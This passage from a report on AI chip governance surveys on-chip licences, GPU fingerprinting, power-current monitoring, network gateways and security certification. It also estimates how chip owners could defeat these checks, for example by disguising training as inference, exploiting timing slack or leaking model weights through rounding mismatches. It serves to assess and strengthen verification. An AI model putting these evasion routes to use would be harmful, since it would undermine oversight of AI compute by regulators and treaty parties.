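Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break, and no product depended on the scheme. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) finds it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied familiar tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The same thoroughness could find flaws in governance hardware, which would probably contain plenty of circuits and code that few experts had examined.

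To illustrate the danger, if somebody found a practical way to forge a fleet's licences for $100,000, the attack would cost $10 a chip across 10,000 chips, plus almost nothing for *v*. This is not a forecast, because HAWK was newer and less tested than the signature schemes in current chips, and published costs leave out searches that found nothing.

The same model had already found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software Anthropic tried it on, including several major cryptographic libraries. This is more relevant than HAWK to a licence check in firmware, because most of the likely attacks on such a check are software attacks. AI should do less to reduce the cost of physical attacks. It may help plan an experiment, but someone still has to buy the laser and prepare each chip.

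Cryptography Engineering describes checking results as the bottleneck in AI-assisted research, because models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones. Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in another of the model's attacks, which was too large to run. Someone attacking a licence check can verify results more easily, because the chip either accepts or rejects a forged licence.

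### Cryptography that nobody can replace

Designers can use the same models to look for flaws before an attacker does. They can search firmware again whenever a better model appears and fix any flaws they find. But they have to finish checking start-up code and wired circuits before manufacture, so a design checked with the models of 2026 may face attackers using the models of 2030.

Petrie's main design hardwires a check for elliptic-curve signatures. Experts have studied these signatures for decades, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge them. Newer schemes are meant to resist quantum computers, though Petrie notes that they are still under review. One of them, HAWK, was attractive mainly for its efficiency, which a very small circuit needs. A designer who had built HAWK into a chip in 2025 would have had no way to replace it after July 2026.

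Designers who need small circuits may also be tempted to use lightweight ciphers, which have had less scrutiny than the standard ones. Anthropic reports a practical attack on one such cipher, LEA, when it is weakened to 13 of its 24 rounds of scrambling. The attack recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, though the full cipher remains unbroken.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of this kind, held up better. The model improved the best attack on a version with 7 of its 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack is still far from practical. Cryptography Engineering expects ciphers like AES to be harder to break than public-key schemes, because these ciphers have a deliberately messy structure. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut, and only a few such problems are known.

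Petrie would include some AES-based security blocks for this reason. But AES uses the same key at both ends, so these blocks would have to store a secret that an attacker could physically extract. This would replace the risk of a mathematical break. Mixing both kinds of block on a chip helps only if an attacker must unlock both kinds to use the chip.

Signatures built from hash functions may avoid this trade-off. The chip can check them with a public key, and their security does not depend on a structured mathematical problem. However, each signature can take up several kilobytes, compared with the 64 bytes typical of elliptic-curve signatures. The extra size would be a nuisance if a chip needed thousands of signatures for every licence, but only a minor one if it needed a few.

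## Checks that need no secret inside the chip

A chip needs a private key to sign statements about its identity or its work, and its owner might be able to extract that key. Some researchers assume this could happen and look for checks that would still work if it did. They either measure physical properties of the chip that are hard to copy, or put the measuring equipment outside the chip, under the control of someone other than the owner.

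### A race inside the GPU

Tee and Happel fingerprint a GPU using the small differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race, over many rounds, to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from one GPU to another, and the record of that order is the fingerprint.

An owner could save a fingerprint and send it again later, so the program starts from a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Before the sale, someone runs the program on each chip with many random seeds and records the fingerprints. A server can later send the chip one of those seeds and check that the fingerprint it returns matches the recorded one. The server then never uses that seed again.

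Tee and Happel ran their test on 24 rented H200s, ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. The better match of two runs was right every time, though with a sample this small the true figure could be as low as 98.5 per cent. Because the test always chose the closest of the 24 registered GPUs, these figures do not show how often an unregistered decoy would pass as a registered chip.

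The larger problem for location checks is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A landmark has to allow for that time before it converts the rest of the delay into a distance. If an owner found a way to compute the fingerprint 1 per cent faster, the time saved would be

0.01 × 2.9 seconds = 29 milliseconds

and the chip could be farther away than it seemed by up to

300,000 km per second × 0.029 seconds ÷ 2 = 4,350 km

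An owner could hide the 1,800 kilometres between Kuala Lumpur and Hainan by cutting the program's running time by only 0.4 per cent. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might improve the program or run the chip above its normal speed. If the program took 3 milliseconds, cutting its running time by 1 per cent would hide only 4.5 kilometres, but a program that short would probably have too few rounds to tell the chips apart. For now, the fingerprint is more promising as a way for an inspector standing next to the server to identify the chip in it.

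Tee and Happel say that the method needs tests on more GPUs and seeds, and that they do not yet know whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes. They also have not ruled out that an owner could simulate a chip well enough to pass the check without it. As a defence, they suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that a new one might still catch an owner who had defeated the known ones. But the verifier needs earlier results from the same chip for comparison, so it would have to write the spare programs before the sale and keep them secret.

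The record of seeds and answers must stay secret too, since anyone who stole it could answer for the chip, but the verifier holds it rather than the owner. Registering enough seeds for one check a day over five years would take about 12 hours per chip, based on 1,825 seeds and eight runs per seed.

### A map of a rented GPU

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a test for a customer who rents a GPU and suspects that the provider has supplied a different one. The customer's program measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. The resulting map goes into a small file, the certificate, along with hashes of the program and its settings.

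The map is very stable. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, access times of about 350 clock cycles typically varied by 0.09 cycles. The map also shows what kind of GPU the customer has. An H200's processing units fall into two groups of 66, each with faster access to its own half of the memory system. A B200's fall into two groups of 74, one on each of its two pieces of silicon, while an older V100 shows no such division.

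The evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is weaker. The program told two GPUs apart with 100 per cent accuracy, but they were different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with different numbers of processing units. For evidence that the map can distinguish two chips of the same model, the paper relies on earlier research by others.

The certificate also contains location evidence. Timings from 168 internet measurement points placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. This calculation uses the speed of light in fibre. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would increase the radius of the tightest circle from 79 to about 118 kilometres.

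More importantly, the measurement points timed replies from an open network port on the machine, and those replies did not depend on the GPU's map. Hashing both results into one certificate prevents anyone from changing them later, but it does not prove that the machine that answered contains the GPU that produced the map. The paper describes the guarantee as "not tamper-proof". The certificate is a useful check on a careless or mildly dishonest cloud company, but it is much less useful against an owner with a laboratory.

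### Timed puzzles

Neither kind of fingerprint shows what a GPU is being used for. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out without trusting the GPU or its host. They sent the GPU puzzles and timed the answers. If the GPU is also running an AI model, the model and the puzzle compete for the same circuits, so the answer arrives later.

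Three of the four tests use calculations: searching for a number whose hash meets a condition, working through a chain of steps that the GPU has to do in order, and multiplying large matrices. Running a language model at the same time visibly delayed the answers on an H100 and on a T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU. However, these tests have to run continuously, which uses power and slows the customer's work.

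The fourth test fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a result that depends on that data. When the data was in the host's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed enough memory to push some of the data out, so the test detected it. This test uses little power, but an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a lawful owner would lose three-quarters of it. The test therefore best suits chips that are supposed to be idle or restricted to small models.

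Monfared and colleagues also use tiny rounding errors to identify which GPU model is answering. These errors are the same on every GPU of that model, so an owner with a spare H100 could have the spare answer while the first H100 trains. The researchers accept this gap. They did not set thresholds or measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses cases, and they describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

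### Measuring the power supply

GPUs have sensors for power and temperature, but the owner's software reads them and can report false values. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the current flowing into an H200 with a probe that the verifier would own. Their software used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

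They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is little evidence of how well the software would detect a new one.

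*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns only what the owner's declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it doesn't need to anticipate disguises. On an H200 running a small AI model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference during a day of tests, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too little data for a reliable rate, but at the same rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

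The monitor depends on an honest recording of the declared work, made on the owner's own chips. If the owner trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it. Testing the monitor on known examples of training exposes some of these failures but not all. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an owner who adapts a disguise to evade it.

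Both studies used a single GPU and assumed its owner could not touch the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need continuous on-site monitoring to prevent the owner from doing so. The regulator also cannot learn from a probe which model the owner is training, or on how many other chips.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Another approach is to monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a gateway device through which all of this traffic would pass. A check would work as follows:

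1. The device computes hashes of the data going in and out and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The data centre's operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks the operator for the data behind them.
4. The operator supplies the data to a protected facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes.
5. The facility repeats the declared computation to see whether the recorded inputs really lead to the recorded outputs.

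If they do, time after time, the verifier can be fairly confident that the operator is not sending out the results of undeclared work. The operator can't invent a false explanation afterwards, because the verifier already has the hashes. The verifier doesn't see customers' messages or the model.

Each side might still suspect that the device serves the other's interests. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can compute the hashes independently and compare them. To stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic, the device overwrites unused parts of each data packet and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values must be random, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

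Storing a year of data would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the data centre itself. The paper assumes a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, with 200 bytes of data sent for each token. That comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million. Better data handling could greatly reduce that cost.

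The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Repeating a computation on a GPU can give slightly different results, so the facility has to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator could use them to carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In the worst case, for 200,000 GPUs:

200,000 × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

At that speed, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The leak would shrink towards zero if operators made their computations exactly repeatable, which recent work suggests is possible with little overhead. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

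### Simple parts that both sides can inspect

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) extends the idea to a complete system for a treaty between rival states. The working paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, places the protected facility inside the operator's data centre. The facility would contain at least three sets of computers: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would all repeat the same work, and no result would leave the facility until their outputs matched.

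Unlike on-chip mechanisms, this approach does not require both sides to trust a digital chip. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The simplest kind of fibre splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory. The equipment can also go into existing data centres, so nobody has to wait for a new generation of chips.

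The system is easier to defend than a locked chip partly because a treaty member that cheats has to stay hidden, which means fooling every layer of monitoring on every attempt. A smuggler trying to break a locked chip can try many times and needs to succeed only once. This reasoning fails if the operator can pass off every mismatch as a technical fault, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

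The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained group, with a device monitoring the cable leading out. Training can involve an entire cluster, so either the monitored group would have to be as large as the cluster, or the devices would have to handle the much faster traffic between chips.

### Guards and undeclared chips

This kind of monitoring depends on the barrier around the data centre. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) states that the devices must intercept all or almost all communication. An operator might bypass them with a hidden radio, signals on the power lines, or an employee carrying a storage drive. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters, with seals and chip fingerprints only as additional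 layers. Physical access remains the central problem, but the verifier has to guard a building and some simple devices instead of the inside of every chip.

If a state expelled the guards, the verifier would know immediately because the hashes would stop arriving, but the system would not stop the chips from working.

The devices also provide no information about chips in undeclared buildings. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their design. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise treats gathering AI chips into data centres that can be monitored as a prerequisite. The approach therefore cannot work for smuggled chips, because their owners will not let anyone install a gateway.

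If states gathered their chips but did not trust the monitoring, *The Closing Window* suggests that they could let each other see all the work their chips were doing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Inspectors can check that a chip has no power without relying on any secret inside it, but its owner then loses all the income from running it.

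## How hardware security is tested, and what has been tested so far

Proposals for on-chip governance usually come with a claim about what an owner cannot do to the chip. Ansari observes that writers on AI governance often treat "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property instead of saying which attacker they have in mind. Security is demonstrated, as opposed to merely claimed, when four conditions hold:

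- The claim names an attacker, such as a reseller, a company or a state.
- It gives that attacker a budget of money, time and chips to ruin.
- Independent testers have attacked real devices within that budget.
- The testers have published what they achieved and what it cost them.

A test of this kind can show that capable people with known resources failed to find an attack, or how much they spent to find one, but it cannot prove that nobody will ever succeed. Anderson's work on the IBM 4758 comes close to meeting the conditions for such a test, although nobody set a budget for it in advance.

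Three other kinds of evidence often replace such a test. One is an argument from the design, such as Petrie's calculation that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of security blocks. Designers need such arguments to decide what to build, but only an attack on the finished hardware can test the assumptions behind them. AMD's scheme of separate keys for each firmware version was sound in design but failed because some fuses lacked write protection.

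Another substitute is a certificate for a different purpose. Nvidia has held one since February 2026, according to *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, an entry on the security certificate tracking website sec-certs. It covers software from Nvidia's vehicle platform, so it has no bearing on whether a data-centre GPU can resist attacks by its owner.

The third is the absence of known attacks, which is most of the evidence for Nvidia's device key.

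### The levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that hold keys and encrypt data. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of the standard, covers 11 areas. One is physical security, and another is "non-invasive security", which concerns attacks such as measuring a device's power consumption without opening it. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) and an overview by the testing company atsec (2019) describe four levels of physical protection:

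| Level | Physical protection required | What it would show about an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Nothing about resistance to the owner |
| 2 | An opaque covering and evidence of tampering | Opening the chip should leave signs for an inspector |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings and erases unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover | The easiest ways in are closed |
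| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, with protection against induced faults | The enclosure is of roughly the same kind as the IBM 4758's |

The H100 has a Level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia get the certificate. A product's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any rated area, so the H100 must have reached at least Level 2 for physical security. Level 2 does not require a chip to resist probing or induced faults, or to erase its keys when attacked.

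The standard exists to protect government data, so the device's owner normally wants the protection to work. If an agency finds signs of tampering on its own GPU, it learns that an intruder has had access to it. Under on-chip governance, the owner may have done the tampering and has no reason to report it.

Dedicated security hardware can reach a higher level. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) describes a plug-in card that companies use to store keys. A heat sink and a block of hard filling material enclose the electronics. The card is rated Level 3 both overall and for physical security, but its rating for non-invasive security is "N/A", so even this certificate is not evidence that the card resists side-channel attacks.

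Certification is also slow compared with the working life of an AI chip. The H100's entry in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a list of products under test, dates from 22 February 2024. The same list includes products added in July 2025, so the H100 had been under test for more than 16 months, nearly half of the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume. The security controller of Vera, Nvidia's newer host processor, was still under review on 6 November 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

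### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria is an international framework for security certificates. A manufacturer states what its product should withstand, and an approved laboratory tests whether it does. This statement may not cover physical protection, so a certified product may not have been tested against physical attacks. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms*, for instance, treats protection against physical tampering as specific to certain uses.

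Smart cards are the most relevant precedent, since the person holding a bank card may be the one attacking it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives laboratories a points system for rating an attack. They score the work of finding it separately from the work of repeating it on another card, then add the two. An imaginary laser attack on a chip might score as follows:

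| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | €10,000 to €200,000: 3 | €10,000 to €200,000: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |

The sum is 25 points. If this were the easiest attack the laboratory found, the chip would be rated as resistant to attackers of "Moderate" potential, which covers scores from 25 to 30. The top rating, "High", starts at 31.

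The system penalises class breaks, in which breaking one chip breaks every chip of the same kind. If the laser attack exposed a master key that every chip shared, the laboratory would give no points for repeating it. The total would fall to 13, below the 16 a chip needs to receive any rating. A regulator would want to distinguish class breaks from attacks that must be repeated on each chip, which the FIPS levels do not do.

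ENISA set its scale for rating attacks with smart cards in mind, and an accelerator is worth far more. An attack rates "High" if, for example, finding it takes experts from two fields more than a month and a €250,000 machine (17 points), and repeating it on each further chip takes one expert a few days with that machine (14 points). Petrie's billion-dollar project could easily pay for this. The scale also treats an attack as impractical if finding it takes 2,000 or more samples of a mass-produced chip. At $30,000 each, 2,000 H100s would cost $60 million, or 6 per cent of that project's budget.

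The amount of testing is also modest. ENISA expects the tests on a new smart-card chip to take about three person-months, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Anderson's group, by contrast, worked on the 4758 for years. The manufacturer can also dispute the score before certification, although the certification body makes the final decision.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) might be a better fit for an accelerator in a protective enclosure. It also scores the attacker's window of opportunity, which for an owner lasts as long as the chip works. A regulator could keep the method of either scheme and raise the thresholds to suit the price of the hardware.

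### Bounties, challenges and attack teams

In a bug bounty, a company or government pays outsiders for each flaw they report. This works well for firmware, because the search continues after the product is on sale and the company can fix what people find. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that the product is secure, since nobody knows how many people looked. People also look for the flaws that the rules reward. If a chipmaker's bounty followed its published threat model, reporting a physical attack that the model excludes would earn nothing.

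A public challenge such as Raspberry Pi's is closer to a demonstration, because contestants attack real devices and the results are public. Contestants could afford to ruin many RP2350s, but ruining ten H100s while learning to attack them would cost $300,000. The sponsor of a similar contest for accelerators would probably have to supply the chips and therefore choose who received them.

At that point a commissioned attack team makes more sense. The sponsor can specify the attacker and the budget, and can give the team resources that outsiders lack. Smart-card laboratories sometimes work with "open samples", chips that let the tester run any test software or bypass some of the protections. ENISA allows this to save time but adds points to the attack's difficulty score, because a real attacker would first have to steal or buy such a chip.

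Petrie and Aarne want an outside team to test the tamper-evident enclosure they propose as a first step. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. A serious test would also be affordable. A team that used up 100 H100s would destroy about $3 million worth of chips, or 1 per cent of the price of a 10,000-chip fleet. For the results to be useful to a regulator, the team would have to report the cost of finding an attack, the cost of repeating it, and the number of chips the team ruined.

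Commissioned reviews can find problems that aren't apparent from a system's design. Gloria Z describes the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which relies on TEEs. The audit heavily emphasized incomplete measurement, where the signed report leaves out a setting that changes what the software does. An operator can then change that setting and still pass attestation without breaking any cryptography.

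Test results are harder to publish when nobody can repair the flaw. A full account of an attack on read-only start-up code, for example, would help every owner who wanted to carry it out. Smart-card laboratories keep such details among themselves, and ENISA's document only outlines each type of attack. The same compromise could work for accelerators if the attacker, the budget and the outcome were public. If only a pass were reported, the other side in a treaty would have to trust the laboratory.

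### Auditing a closed chip

Testers get further when they know how the product works. Gu and colleagues had to work out how Nvidia's confidential mode operates without a full specification. Most of the relevant parts are closed, and the system is complicated because Nvidia built the new protections on top of older components. Nvidia's diagrams show the GPU's security processors with little explanation of what they do. The patents contain more detail, but in abstract legal language that could describe many designs.

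The researchers had to match 1,588 kinds of command to their names before they could make sense of the messages between the driver and the GPU. They could not examine some of the software at all, and for those parts they offered "reasoned speculation" about how Nvidia must have protected the data. They could have spent that effort looking for weaknesses. They conclude that the closed system, the missing specifications and the complexity "hinder comprehensive security verification".

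Gloria Z considers auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs to govern AI. For example, tests on real chips could not reveal whether someone had misused the vendor's certifying key to sign reports for chips that do not exist. A foreign government would have to trust the vendor, and probably the vendor's government too.

Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the finished chip matches it. An auditor can sometimes check software by compiling the published code and confirming that its hash matches that of the running program, but silicon has no equivalent hash. To check a chip, the auditor has to destroy it, taking it apart layer by layer and comparing images of it with the design.

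Doing this to a random sample, as Petrie proposes, would be expensive. If someone had altered 1 per cent of H100s, a sample of 300 would probably include an altered chip, but it would cost about $9 million. If someone at the foundry had altered the design itself, every chip would contain the change, so a few samples would be enough. The auditor would still have to recognise the change among 80 billion transistors. Giving an auditor access to the factory might help, but Gloria Z points out that everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

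*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that checks built into the AI chip will have "irreparable design flaws" that let owners get around them, unless there is a major effort to prevent this, possibly including the replacement of millions of insecure chips. Its main argument is that the same chip both does the work and checks it, so any improvement in security may delay or change the whole product, which a company competing on speed will resist. Separate verification hardware could be simpler and could be developed on its own timetable.

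AMD's Milan processors support this forecast, since a flaw in their unchangeable code led to the loss of the root seed. The Xbox One's small, heavily reviewed start-up code is a counterexample. The argument is therefore stronger against complicated mechanisms, such as metering a training run, than against a simple signature check.

### The case for open designs

Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as projects that already publish designs for security chips. Some of these designs are in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Gloria Z argues that components tend to become public goods when parties that distrust each other have to share them, as happened with encryption algorithms and the core of operating systems. With an open design, researchers could start looking for flaws on the first day, and two rival governments could examine the same documents.

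Manufacturers have reasons to refuse. Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, at least for a while, and it earns points under the Common Criteria system. In the imaginary laser attack above, the design was public. If the attacker instead needed information that the maker shared only with a few internal teams, finding the attack would score 6 more points. The total would rise from 25 to 31, moving the same chip from "Moderate" to "High". Companies presumably also worry about showing their work to competitors.

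The argument for secrecy is reasonable for a bank card but much weaker under a treaty, where rival governments would need to examine the design and might be able to steal the documents anyway. Secrecy also did not prevent outsiders from finding the missing write protection in an undocumented part of AMD's processor. The commercial worry would shrink if companies disclosed only the designs of the root of trust and the licence check, since neither makes the chip faster than a competitor's. It would still be hard to verify how that small part was fabricated, but an auditor would have far less silicon to examine.

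### What has been tested

The table lists the main claims alongside the published tests. The mechanisms in the last three rows do not need a secret inside the chip.

| Mechanism and claim | Who makes the claim | Attacker named | Published tests | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation: a report comes from a genuine GPU running approved firmware | Nvidia | The machine's operator, without sophisticated physical attacks | Gu and colleagues on an H100; TEE.fail, which bypassed the GPU's key | A physical attack on the device key by a team with a stated budget |
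| Host TEE: the operator cannot read or alter a customer's work | Intel and AMD | The operator's software; physical attacks are out of scope | TEE.fail; Shen and Qin on AMD's Milan | New hardware, since owners can defeat the tested machines |
| Timed location check: a chip is near a landmark | IAPS; CSET ranks it first among the options | Smugglers, but not advanced adversaries | A demonstration with cooperative H100s; CSET's simulations | A trial against an owner trying to falsify the result |
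| Firmware licence: existing chips stop without permission | Petrie | Smugglers without costly laboratory equipment | An analysis of Nvidia's public documents | A working version for testers to attack |
| Embedded off-switch: unlocking 10,000 chips is impractical | Petrie | A secret project with $1 billion; ideally a state | Forzani's simulation of a simpler switch | A manufactured chip with many security blocks |
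| FlexHEG enclosure: tampering leaves evidence or disables the chip | Petrie and Aarne, with colleagues | Eventually a state | Trials of separate parts, such as radio sensors | A complete enclosure around a working accelerator |
| GPU fingerprint: a chip is the one registered | Tee and Happel | An owner who has copied the device key | 24 rented H200s | Transport, ageing and an owner who simulates the chip |
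| Power monitoring: hidden training shows in the current | Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson | An owner who disguises training but cannot touch the probe | Single H200s | Whole clusters and owners who adapt |
| Network gateway: undeclared results cannot leave | Cankaya and colleagues | A state that operates the data centre | None, as the team has not built the device | A prototype and a team trying to smuggle data past it |

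No mechanism in the table meets all four conditions for demonstrated security against an owner with a laboratory. Host TEEs have had the most thorough independent testing, and owners can defeat them. The lack of similar results for the untested designs is not evidence that they are secure, because most of them do not yet exist in a form that anyone could attack.

### CNAS's timetable and its call for tests

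In January 2024, CNAS published an estimate that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to 4 years. Counting from then, that means between July 2025 and January 2028.

The shorter period has passed without a public demonstration that an AI accelerator can withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory. In June 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that a basic tamper-evident enclosure was one to three years away, and in April 2026 Ansari classed attestation that could resist attacks by a state as needing research. The CNAS estimate could still be right, because it counts the time firms spend on the work rather than the time since the report. By that estimate, a company that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

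CNAS also recommended granting export licences according to the destination and the chip's security features, so that governments would rely on the mechanisms in difficult places only after they had worked in easier ones. It proposed that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, run attack teams and bug bounties to test them. As a first step, CNAS suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of AI chips already on sale.

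The best-known tests since then have come from elsewhere. University researchers carried out the TEE.fail attacks. IBM and Ohio State University studied the H100, partly with money from the US National Science Foundation. Raspberry Pi paid for attacks on its microcontroller, and the British agency ARIA commissioned design work on FlexHEG. This work is useful, but it is not the staged programme of attacks on AI chips that CNAS described.

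If a mechanism is ready to test, the one-year deadline in the Chip Security Act would leave time for an evaluation as long as a smart card's, but not for anything like the years that Anderson's group spent on the 4758.
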